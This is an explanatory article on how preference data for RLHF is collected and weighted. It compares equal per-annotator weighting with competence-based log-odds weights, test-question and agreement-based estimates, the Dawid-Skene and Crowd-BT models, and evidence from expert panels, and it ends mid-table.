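# Competence-weighted and equally weighted annotators in preference data

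## Preference data and two ways to count annotators

Preference data is a record of people's choices between alternative answers from an AI model. Developers use it to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and at that stage they tend to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased speech. To steer a model towards better answers, developers pay annotators, people who judge model outputs for training or evaluation, to say which of two answers they prefer. Most people find this much easier than writing a good answer. Developers usually then use these choices to change the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

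Annotators often disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each person's judgment. One tradition treats the judgments as evidence about a right answer and gives accurate annotators more weight, while another treats them as votes and weights everyone equally. Which fits better depends largely on what the annotators are judging, and the ordinary training procedure follows neither by default.

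### From the annotator's screen to the trained model

Each item of preference data is a comparison, made up of a prompt, two responses, and an annotator's choice between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected these comparisons. The annotator chats with a model and at each turn picks the more helpful and honest of two responses, and the conversation continues from there. The annotator also marks how strong the preference is, on a scale with eight points and no option for a tie, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF. Before training, the researchers reduce these grades to a choice of one response over the other. The choice is relative, so the chosen response may also be wrong, only less so than the other.

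The developer then trains a reward model on the comparisons. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that for any prompt and response it outputs a single number, the reward. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects rewards with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for A gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the quantity to maximise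 as an average over all n comparisons:

(1/n) Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the last stage, the language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for diverging from the starting model limits how much the language model can exploit flaws in the reward model. Annotators don't need to see these responses, because the reward model generalizes from a limited set of their choices to prompts and responses that nobody has judged.

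Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Its objective comes from the same Bradley-Terry formula and averages over comparisons in the same way, so it has the same problem of how much each annotator's judgment should count.

### One split, two questions

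Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. Response A states one figure and response B states half that figure. Five annotators compare the two responses, and three choose A and two choose B.

At most one figure is right, and the annotators' choices don't affect which. The split is only evidence about the answer, so the developer should consider which annotators are likely to be right. If the two who chose B are pharmacists who get such questions right 95% of the time, and the other three were guessing, then the three votes for A carry no information and the developer should go with B. Where competence (the probability that an annotator gives the right answer) differs less, log-odds weights determine exactly how many middling annotators it takes to outweigh a few good ones.

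Suppose the user has admitted to taking too many tablets, and both responses state the correct dose. Response A breaks the news gently and response B is blunt. The annotators again divide three to two. No reference book lists the right tone, and the pharmacists' training doesn't give their preferences about tone extra weight. The developer can learn from the five annotators how many people want each kind of answer, and each annotator is equally good evidence of their own wishes. Letting the two pharmacists prevail would give all users the tone that pharmacists like.

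The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. Whether a blunt warning gets more people to stop taking tablets is a factual question that a trial could settle. Annotators might pick the blunt answer because they think it does, which is evidence about that question, or because they like plain speech, which is a vote. The data records both choices the same way. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, as with poems or tone. Real datasets are more mixed. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model, 45.6% asked for generated text and 11.2% for brainstorming, but another 15% were questions to answer.

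The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the difference. If the developer enters the five choices as five separate comparisons, the best fit in either case is a 60% probability for A, which corresponds to a reward about 0.41 higher for A. That 60% accurately records opinion on tone, but as a judgment about a dose it reflects only the headcount and would be the same whether the pharmacists were in the majority or the minority.

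The finished model can give gentle answers much more than 60% of the time. Under the standard objective, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/τ), up to a common scaling factor, where τ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. If two responses start out equally likely and τ is, for illustration, 0.1, the odds of 3 to 2 are raised to the tenth power, which makes them about 58 to 1, and users get the gentle answer roughly 98% of the time. A small shift in weights among five annotators, if it reversed the majority, could therefore reverse nearly all of the model's answers.

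### Where the two traditions come from

Both ways of counting are much older than language models. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, present them as two views of voting. In the first, voters want different things, and voting is a way to reach a compromise. In the second, some candidates are objectively better, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are.

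The second view goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 modelled jurors as each reaching the correct verdict with the same fixed probability. If that probability is above one half and jurors err independently, a larger jury is more likely to be right. Because Condorcet's jurors were equally accurate, they had equal votes. Statistical models of annotator error also treat annotators as fallible, but allow some to be more accurate than others. Some of the reward models that Liu and colleagues survey include a number for each annotator that measures how closely their choices follow the underlying reward.

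The study of voting as compromise has some of the same origins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* names Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda as the founders of voting theory, and the encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field's expansion in the twentieth century to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Much of this work takes preferences as given and concerns the conditions that a fair rule for combining them should meet. One of these is anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same when voters swap ballots.

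Neither body of theory fits RLHF without alteration. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters in a textbook election rank every candidate, whereas annotators see different, tiny fractions of the possible responses. The annotators may not resemble the public. RLHF also produces a function for scoring responses that do not exist yet, rather than a winner. "One person, one vote" has no automatic meaning here, because people cast different numbers of votes on different questions. Annotators may also be neither witnesses nor voters, since Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds a role in which they only extend the developer's own judgment to new cases.

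### Recruitment, removal and aggregation

Developers change how much influence annotators have when they decide whom to recruit, whom to remove, and how to combine the remaining judgments. They rarely give an individual annotator an explicit weight.

Anyone who isn't recruited as an annotator has a weight of zero. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and kept those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They did not select workers for agreement with the researchers, which they later measured at about 63%. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a test of sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models that handle several media,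 the annotators were a small group of PhD students. Choosing careful or educated people makes sense when the task is to catch a wrong dose, but when it is to decide what tone an answer should have, it leaves that decision to people with a particular schooling.

Quotas within the pool have a similar effect. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset called MultiPref, which has four choices for each pair of responses: two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A majority vote determines the label. Each vote counts once, but experts cast half the votes on every item, far more than their share of the general population. If annotators have equal workloads, doubling the number of pharmacists in a pool has on average the same effect on training as counting each pharmacist twice.

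Excluding judgments after collection gives them a weight of zero. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) excluded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Few people would object to excluding someone who had not read the answers, but other criteria can have large effects on the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that filtering out annotators who gave highly inconsistent ratings flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

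Developers also remove individual comparisons. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the annotator had marked the weakest available preference, which reduces the influence of people with mild opinions. *Omni-Reward* dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus. A rule like that could delete the three-to-two split over tone, leaving no trace of the disagreement in the reward model. Filtering does not reliably improve accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that their attempts at filtering generally made the reward model worse. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but still better to keep than to discard.

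Aggregation, which combines several judgments on one item, is the step most like a vote. The developer can pass all five choices to the reward model or replace them with the majority's. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label among three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which is an improvement if the researchers are a fair guide to the right answer. On tone, a majority label discards the judgments of the two people who wanted bluntness. Coyne argues for keeping the proportion of annotators who chose each label when the aim is to estimate the standards of a varied community. Often an item has only one judgment. In Anthropic's chat interface, a single annotator makes each choice, and judgments are combined only in the training objective.

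### Weight per comparison and weight per person

The training objective gives each comparison a weight of 1/n, regardless of who made it. An annotator who judges 1,000 items therefore counts 100 times as much as one who judges 10. Bai and colleagues write that they treated all comparisons as "binary and of equal weight", but this gave annotators unequal weight because some judged many more items than others. At an early stage, roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, and everyone else had produced the rest.

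Such uneven workloads are common on crowdsourcing platforms. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) examined three large datasets in which workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or verified such work. The busiest fifth of the workers did between 89% and 92% of the work. Pooling preference data with this pattern gives more influence to annotators who work faster or have more spare time, which is hard to justify on either view of what annotators are for. If the aim is to find the right dose, the developer needs to know whether prolific annotators are more accurate. Practice may help, and Bai and colleagues thought that quality probably improved as their project went on, though they also suspected that experienced annotators drifted towards more esoteric conversations. If the aim is to count preferences about tone, a person's wishes should not matter more because that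 person completed more items.

Equal weight per person must therefore be a deliberate choice. One method is to multiply each comparison by 1/k, where k is the number of comparisons its annotator made. Someone who made 1,000 comparisons then contributes 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, and someone who made 10 contributes 10 × 1/10 = 1. But in a pool of those two people, the second person's 10 comparisons determine half of the objective, and any careless choice among them has about 50 times the influence it had when all comparisons counted equally. By the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 1,010 comparisons give about as much precision as 40 equally weighted ones.

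The developer can avoid most of that loss by capping the number of comparisons per person or by drawing an annotator at random for each comparison. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes the random draw in its theoretical model, so every annotator has the same expected share of the data. That assumption fails in a marketplace where the fastest workers take most of the tasks, so results that depend on it may not apply to comparisons collected there.

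Preference data is already routinely weighted in other ways. The InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produces 6 to 36 pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss by the number of pairs so that a long ranking would not outweigh a short one. They also limited each user to 200 prompts. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models because preference data is noisy and comes from many places. Weighting by annotator requires little more than a record of who made each comparison.

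## How much weight a more accurate annotator deserves

In the painkiller example, suppose exactly one of the two doses is right. The developer wants to combine the annotators' choices in the way that most often picks the right dose. If the annotators are equally accurate, a majority vote does this. If one of them is much more accurate than the rest, the developer may do better to ignore everyone else.

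### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) states Condorcet's jury theorem for equally competent voters who choose between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

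If every annotator has a competence of 0.6, the majority vote is right 68% of the time with 5 annotators, about 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101. The encyclopedia compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin that is slightly biased towards the truth.

By the same arithmetic, it takes a majority vote of about 40 annotators with accuracy 0.6 to match one annotator with accuracy 0.9. The theorem doesn't cover pools that contain both kinds of annotator, but Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the best rule for such pools in 1982.

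### Deriving the log-odds weight

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which describes how new evidence changes the odds of a claim. If responses A and B appear in random order, it is reasonable to treat them as equally likely to be right before anyone votes, so the odds start at 1 to 1.

Now an annotator with competence p chooses A. If A is right, the probability of this choice is p. If B is right, the choice is an error, which has probability 1 − p (assuming the annotator is equally accurate in both cases). The new odds for A are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities:

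odds after the vote = odds before the vote × p / (1 − p)

A vote for A from an annotator with accuracy 0.9 multiplies the odds that A is better by 9, and a vote from one with accuracy 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. A vote for B divides the odds by the same number. Because the annotators' errors are independent, the developer can update the odds one vote at a time.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

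log odds for A = (sum of log(p / (1 − p)) for those who chose A) − (the same sum for those who chose B)

Each person's vote has the weight log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person is right, and counts as positive for A and negative for B. If the sum is above zero, A is more likely to be right. This weighted vote therefore always selects the more probable answer, and no other rule can be right more often.

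If one answer is more likely before any annotations are counted, the developer adds the log of those starting odds to the total. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption, because the starting odds are easy to estimate from data.

| Competence | Effect of one vote on the odds | Log-odds weight | Equivalent number of annotators at 0.6 |
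|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | × 1.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.7 | × 2.3 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | × 4 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | × 9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | × 99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

An annotator who guesses, and so has a competence of 0.5, gets zero weight. Above 0.5, the weight rises slowly at first and then steeply, without limit as competence approaches 1. Below 0.5 it is negative, because an annotator who is usually wrong provides evidence for the opposite answer. In *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) recommend ignoring such annotators instead of reversing their votes. A malicious annotator who expected a reversal could answer correctly and push the group towards the wrong answer.

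### One expert and four others

In a pool with one expert whose accuracy is 0.9 and four annotators whose accuracy is 0.6, the expert has a weight of 2.20. The others have 0.41 each, or 1.62 together, so the expert outvotes them even if all four disagree. When they do, the odds are 9 / 1.5⁴, or about 1.8 to 1, in the expert's favour, so the expert is right 64% of the time. The weighted vote always matches the expert's, so its accuracy is also 90%.

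In an equal vote, at least three of the five annotators have to be right. When the expert is right, at least two of the other four must also be right, which has a probability of 0.821. When the expert is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which has a probability of 0.475. The accuracy of the vote is therefore 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475, or 78.6%. Its error rate is 21.4%, more than double the expert's 10%.

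Six annotators with 0.6 accuracy have a combined weight of 2.43, enough to outvote the expert if they are unanimous, while five have only 2.03, which is not enough. But six such annotators rarely all disagree with the expert, and when they do, they are right only 56% of the time. Using all six alongside the expert therefore raises accuracy from 90% to just 90.1%.

Less accurate people help more when the experts can disagree. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three other voters who are each right 60% of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one expert alone. A weighted vote, in which the other three decide only when the experts disagree, is right 92.7% of the time.

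The weights show whose side to take in a disagreement. They are a poorer guide to whom to recruit. For known competences, Berend and Kontorovich prove that the error of the best rule depends on a quantity they call the committee potential:

Φ = sum of (p − ½) × log(p / (1 − p))

The probability of error is at most e^(−Φ/2), and it can approach zero only if Φ grows without limit. The expert adds 0.88 to Φ and each annotator at 0.6 adds 0.04, so one expert contributes as much to Φ as 22 of the others, although the expert's vote weighs only 5.4 times as much as one of theirs. The bound is loose for small pools. In the five-person example it is 59%, while the true error rate is 10%.

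### Test questions and lucky scores

So far we have assumed that the developer knows each annotator's competence. In practice, the developer has to estimate it. The most direct way is to give annotators test questions with known answers and count how many they get right, though some methods work without an answer key. The simplest way to use the results is to put each annotator's share of correct answers into the log-odds formula as if it were their true competence.

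Weights estimated from short tests can be badly wrong. An annotator whose true competence is 0.6 scores 9 or 10 out of 10 about 5% of the time. In the five-person pool, the chance that at least one of the four weaker annotators does so is 17%. A score of 9 gives a weight of 2.20, the same as the real expert's. A perfect score gives an infinite weight, so that annotator decides every item alone. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) also warns that, with few test items, an annotator of any competence can end up with an unlimited weight.

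High scores are even less reliable when experts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have a competence of 0.9 and the other 950 have 0.6. On a ten-question test, about 37 of the experts score 9 or 10, but so do about 44 of the others. These high scorers have an average competence of only 0.74, which merits a weight of about 1.03, less than half the weight the formula gives for a score of 9. If the test has 20 questions and the threshold is 18, only 0.4% of the 0.6 annotators pass, and they make up about one in eleven of the high scorers.

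A developer can also correct for luck by combining each score with prior information about the pool. In the Bayesian version that Berend and Kontorovich analyse, the developer starts as if each annotator had already answered α questions correctly and β incorrectly. Someone who then gets k of m test questions right has a weight of

log((α + k) / (β + m − k))

If the developer expects most people's accuracy to be near 0.6, α = 6 and β = 4 would be sensible. A score of 9 out of 10 then gives a weight of log(15/5), or 1.10, and a perfect score gives 1.39 instead of infinity. The starting values matter less as the number of test questions grows.

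### What estimated weights can achieve

Berend and Kontorovich show that when the developer has to estimate competence, no rule is best for every possible set of true competences. The raw log-odds weights approach the performance of the ideal ones as every annotator answers more test questions. However, their general bound requires about 7,700 test questions per annotator to guarantee with 95% confidence that all five weights in the example are within 0.4 of their true values. The bound is very cautious, and a standard approximation suggests that a few hundred would be enough. The Bayesian weights are optimal if the starting assumptions are correct, but Berend and Kontorovich could not work out how often the resulting decisions would be wrong.

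They also study a simpler weight, the estimated competence minus one half. It is always finite, so it can be used even after a single test question. It also favors highly competent annotators less. Someone with a competence of 0.9 counts 4 times as much as someone at 0.6, compared with 5.4 times under the log-odds rule.

Berend and Kontorovich compared these options in two simulations with five experts. In the first, they chose the competences to make the simple weights perform as badly as possible relative to the ideal ones. The raw log-odds weights still needed about 13 test questions per expert before they outperformed the alternatives. In the second, competences were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The raw weights then needed about 60 questions to overtake the simple ones, and the Bayesian weights were best throughout. Equal voting was right only half of the time because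 the average expert was no better than chance. A developer who hires people with some care starts with much more accurate annotators and would gain less from weighting.

Small errors in the weights often have no effect. In the five-person pool, the expert outvotes the other four at any estimated competence above about 0.835, so estimates of 0.85 and 0.95 lead to the same decisions. Bai, Wang and colleagues found in numerical tests with four sources that overestimates tend to do more harm than underestimates, and the same is true in the five-person pool. If the developer estimates the expert's competence at 0.8 instead of 0.9, accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. If the developer estimates one of the weaker annotators at 0.9, accuracy falls to 81%, because that person can now cancel the expert's vote. This is still better than the 78.6% from an equal vote.

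Bai, Wang and colleagues also prove that unbiased estimates lead to only a limited loss of accuracy. For example, if the true competences in the five-person pool are all within 0.05 of the estimates, the loss is at most about 4 percentage points. "Unbiased" here means that people with an estimate of, for example, 0.9 have an average competence of 0.9. Raw test scores don't meet this condition, as the example of the 1,000 applicants showed, so the result supports weights that correct for luck, not weights based on raw scores.

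The answer key may be wrong too. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) models a judge who rates experts by how often they agree with the judge's own answers. The five experts have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The group is right 90% of the time with ideal weights and 82% with equal votes. With weights from a judge who is right only 60% of the time, the group is still right 89.8% of the time. The judge's errors shrink every expert's weight but keep the weights in roughly the right proportion. This result assumes that the judge knows exactly how often each expert agrees with them, and that the judge's mistakes are independent of the experts'. The weights would be worse if they came from a short test, or from a key whose author shares the annotators' misconceptions.

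### Evidence from expert panels and forecasting

The longest record of weighting people by test questions comes from the Classical Model, a method that Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. Experts on subjects such as volcanoes or food-borne disease give a best estimate and a 90% range for each unknown quantity. They do the same for calibration questions from their field, to which the analysts know or will soon learn the answers. The analysts score each expert on statistical accuracy, roughly whether the truth falls inside the expert's ranges as often as it should, and on informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and experts below a cutoff for statistical accuracy usually get no weight.

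Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 of these panels, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. When they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one panel. That is a lenient test, so they also set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weighting then won in 26 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of so many wins would be about 0.001.

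*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 panels with 530 experts, and performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of them. Its statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting, where a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, but it did better overall because its ranges were narrower. An annotator who picks one of two responses gives no range, so this part of the advantage may not carry over to preference data.

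The results for best estimates are closer to the annotator's task. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older panels in which the performance-weighted estimate was nearer to the truth in 74% of 75 million test predictions. These predictions came from repeatedly dividing up the same few dozen panels, so they are far from independent. In the newer data, Cooke and colleagues compared performance weighting, and equal weighting of the experts' full ranges, with a plain average of the experts' best estimates. The plain average's errors were 1.65 times as large as those of performance weighting and 1.46 times as large as those of equal weighting. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the ranges, and the weights reduced the remaining error by a little over a tenth.

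Other tests have been less favourable to performance weighting. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen tested it by removing one question at a time and predicting it from the rest. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 panels but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke object that removing single questions is biased against performance weights, because taking out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for that question. The objection is reasonable, but Cooke devised the performance-weighting method and co-wrote both of the favourable studies.

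The panels do provide good evidence that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences in scores, with significance levels between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 earlier panels were statistically accurate. Credentials are a poor substitute for testing because good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, as Cooke wrote in *Resources*.

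Economists have often found that a plain average of several forecasts matches or beats an average with weights estimated from past errors, although good weights should in theory improve it. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. One common explanation is estimation error. When forecasters are similar, the ideal weights are nearly equal, and estimating them from a short record adds mostly noise. The psychologist Robyn Dawes similarly argued that formulas with unit weights, which add up relevant predictors and count each equally, often predict new cases about as well as formulas with carefully fitted weights.

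David Budescu and Eva Chen had more success with a different kind of weight. They measured how the group's forecasts changed when they left each person out, and gave weight only to people whose absence made the forecasts worse. This beat both the plain average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. Their method gives little weight to someone who is accurate but repeats what everyone else thinks, whereas the log-odds rule would give that person the full weight for their accuracy.

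### When weighting pays

Competence weights need questions that have a right answer. A developer could write an answer key for the tone of a reply, but annotators' scores would only show how closely their taste matched the developer's, rather than how competent they were. Weights are also more useful when each item has several judgments. Many comparisons in preference data have only one, so the developer can't weigh annotators against each other and can use competence only to decide how far to trust the label.

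The annotators must also differ enough for the weights to change some decisions. Three annotators with accuracies of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 have weights of 0.62, 0.85 and 1.10. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the weighted vote always matches a simple majority, and testing the annotators would waste money. Abramowitz and Mattei cite simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which ideal weights did little better than equal ones, and the gap depended on how widely competence varied. Cooke's panels fit this pattern. Performance weighting scored about twice as high as equal weighting where it gave all the weight to one outstanding expert, and about 1.4 times as high elsewhere.

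Asking enough test questions is more practical when each annotator does a lot of work. Sixty questions equal only 3% of the workload of someone who will judge 2,000 comparisons, but they are a large burden for someone who will judge 100. When a few people produce most of the data, as in Anthropic's early collection, the developer can cover most of it by testing only them. The questions should resemble the real work, because people who are good at one kind of task can be worse than chance at another. A pharmacist's score on questions about doses is a poor measure of how well they judge computer code. If the developer can't ask enough questions, it can use weights that correct for luck, or limit how much the weights vary. Romaniega Sancho, for example, proposes giving everyone a weight between 1 and a fixed maximum.

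Finally, the annotators' errors must be nearly independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. If six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 all copy the dose from the same unreliable website, they provide only one person's evidence, so their combined weight should be 0.41 instead of 2.43. If the developer adds up their weights as if their errors were independent, the six will overrule the pharmacist, who is right 86% of the time in this example.

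## Estimating accuracy from agreement between annotators

Test questions need an answer key, which most comparisons don't have. The developer can still see how often annotators agree, which is indirect evidence of their competence. Two annotators who usually identify the better response will usually choose the same one, while someone who guesses will match each of them only half the time. Truth discovery methods use these patterns to estimate the right answers and each annotator's accuracy together.

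*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle behind these methods. A source that often provides true information gets a high reliability estimate, and a claim gains credibility when reliable sources support it. Each estimate depends on the other, so most methods start with a guess and then update the two in turn until they stop changing.

### Why agreement is evidence of accuracy

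Suppose three annotators answer many questions with two options each. Their competences are fixed and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for annotators with competences p₁ and p₂

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This becomes simpler if we measure how far each person is above guessing, with d = 2p − 1. A guesser has d = 0 and a perfect annotator has d = 1. Then

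2 × agreement − 1 = d₁ × d₂

Suppose the first and second annotators agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The products d₁d₂, d₁d₃ and d₂d₃ are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64, so d₁ is 0.8 and the first annotator's competence is 0.9. The same calculation gives competences of 0.8 for the second annotator and 0.6 for the third.

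With two annotators there is one equation and two unknowns, so the developer can't tell from their agreement rate which is better. The square root also has a negative solution. Competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, with every right answer swapped for the wrong one. The developer has to rule this out by assuming that annotators are mostly better than chance. Estimating the rates precisely also takes a lot of data. If two people share only 100 questions, a true agreement rate of 58% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, more than the gap between the second and third rates in the example.

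### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate how often individual observers make errors in patient records when the patient's true response is not available. Statisticians still use the model for similar problems. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, for example, applies it to anaesthetists who assess the health of the same patients.

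For questions with two options, a simplified version works like this:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator against these guesses.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving each vote the log-odds weight that matches its annotator's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the five annotators from the painkiller example have judged six comparisons about doses, with the painkiller question as comparison 6. Ana and Ben are the pharmacists, but the developer doesn't know that.

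| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eli | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

Ana and Ben match the majority on five of the six comparisons, Cara and Dev on four, and Eli on three. Their estimated competences are therefore 5/6, 5/6, 4/6, 4/6 and 3/6. A vote from Ana or Ben multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 5, a vote from Cara or Dev multiplies them by 2, and Eli's vote leaves them unchanged. On comparison 6, the odds are 5 × 5 = 25 for B against 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for A, so the algorithm now selects B, the two pharmacists' answer, with a probability of 86%. It keeps the majority's answer on the other five comparisons, with probabilities of 96% or more.

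In the next round, annotators receive partial credit. Someone who chose B on comparison 6 gets 0.86 of a point, and someone who chose A gets 0.14.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eli | Probability of B on comparison 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 86% |
| Round 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 99.8% |

The odds for B have risen from about 6 to 1 to about 540 to 1 without any new votes. Further rounds push Ana's and Ben's estimated competence towards 1 and their weights towards infinity. As with perfect scores on short tests, prior information about the pool can keep the weights finite.

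The full algorithm keeps a separate error rate for each possible true answer. These rates form a table called a confusion matrix, which can show, for example, that a doctor often misses a disease but rarely diagnoses it in patients who don't have it. The algorithm also estimates how common each answer is. A guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, extends the model to cases where not everyone judges every item, as in most preference data.

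Dawid and Skene called their procedure, an early use of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than those near it without being the best overall, so the starting guess matters. Li and colleagues point out that most truth discovery methods begin with equal weights and so may depend on the majority being right. They cite a task in which 62% of the true responses came from only one or two of 18 systems. A small set of known answers can help the algorithm start from a good guess, so a developer who can't give every annotator a long test may still benefit from giving a short one.

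You can't tell from known answers whether Ben copied Ana. One way to try to detect copying is to look for sources that share many mistakes, since independent sources rarely do. Li and colleagues note that this doesn't work when people copy from a good source.

### Reliability inside the Bradley-Terry model

The simplified Dawid-Skene algorithm treats each comparison as a separate question and needs several votes on each. A reward model scores every response with the same function, which links the comparisons. Researchers can therefore test an annotator's choices against what the reward model has learned from the other annotators, even if nobody else judged the same pair.

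In 2013, Chen, Bennett and colleagues, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model for ranking a set of items from crowdsourced comparisons. The model, known as Crowd-BT, adds a reliability η (eta) between 0 and 1 for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

An annotator with η = 1 follows the ordinary formula, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 follows the formula with the responses swapped. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes this as a combination of Dawid-Skene and Bradley-Terry. Training adjusts the rewards and reliabilities together.

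Sparse data can again produce extreme estimates. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains that Chen and colleagues suggested adding a fictitious item and a perfect annotator who compares it with every real item twice, with one win and one loss. These invented results pull the scores of rarely judged items towards the middle. Crowd-BT remains a standard baseline, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares against it.

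Work on RLHF often uses a different parameter, called rationality and written β. It multiplies the difference in rewards:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

A high β means that the annotator nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, and β = 0 means guessing. Crowd-BT and rationality differ in the mistakes they expect:

| Lead of A over B in reward | Ordinary formula | Crowd-BT, η = 0.9 | Rationality, β = 0.5 |
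|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 73% |
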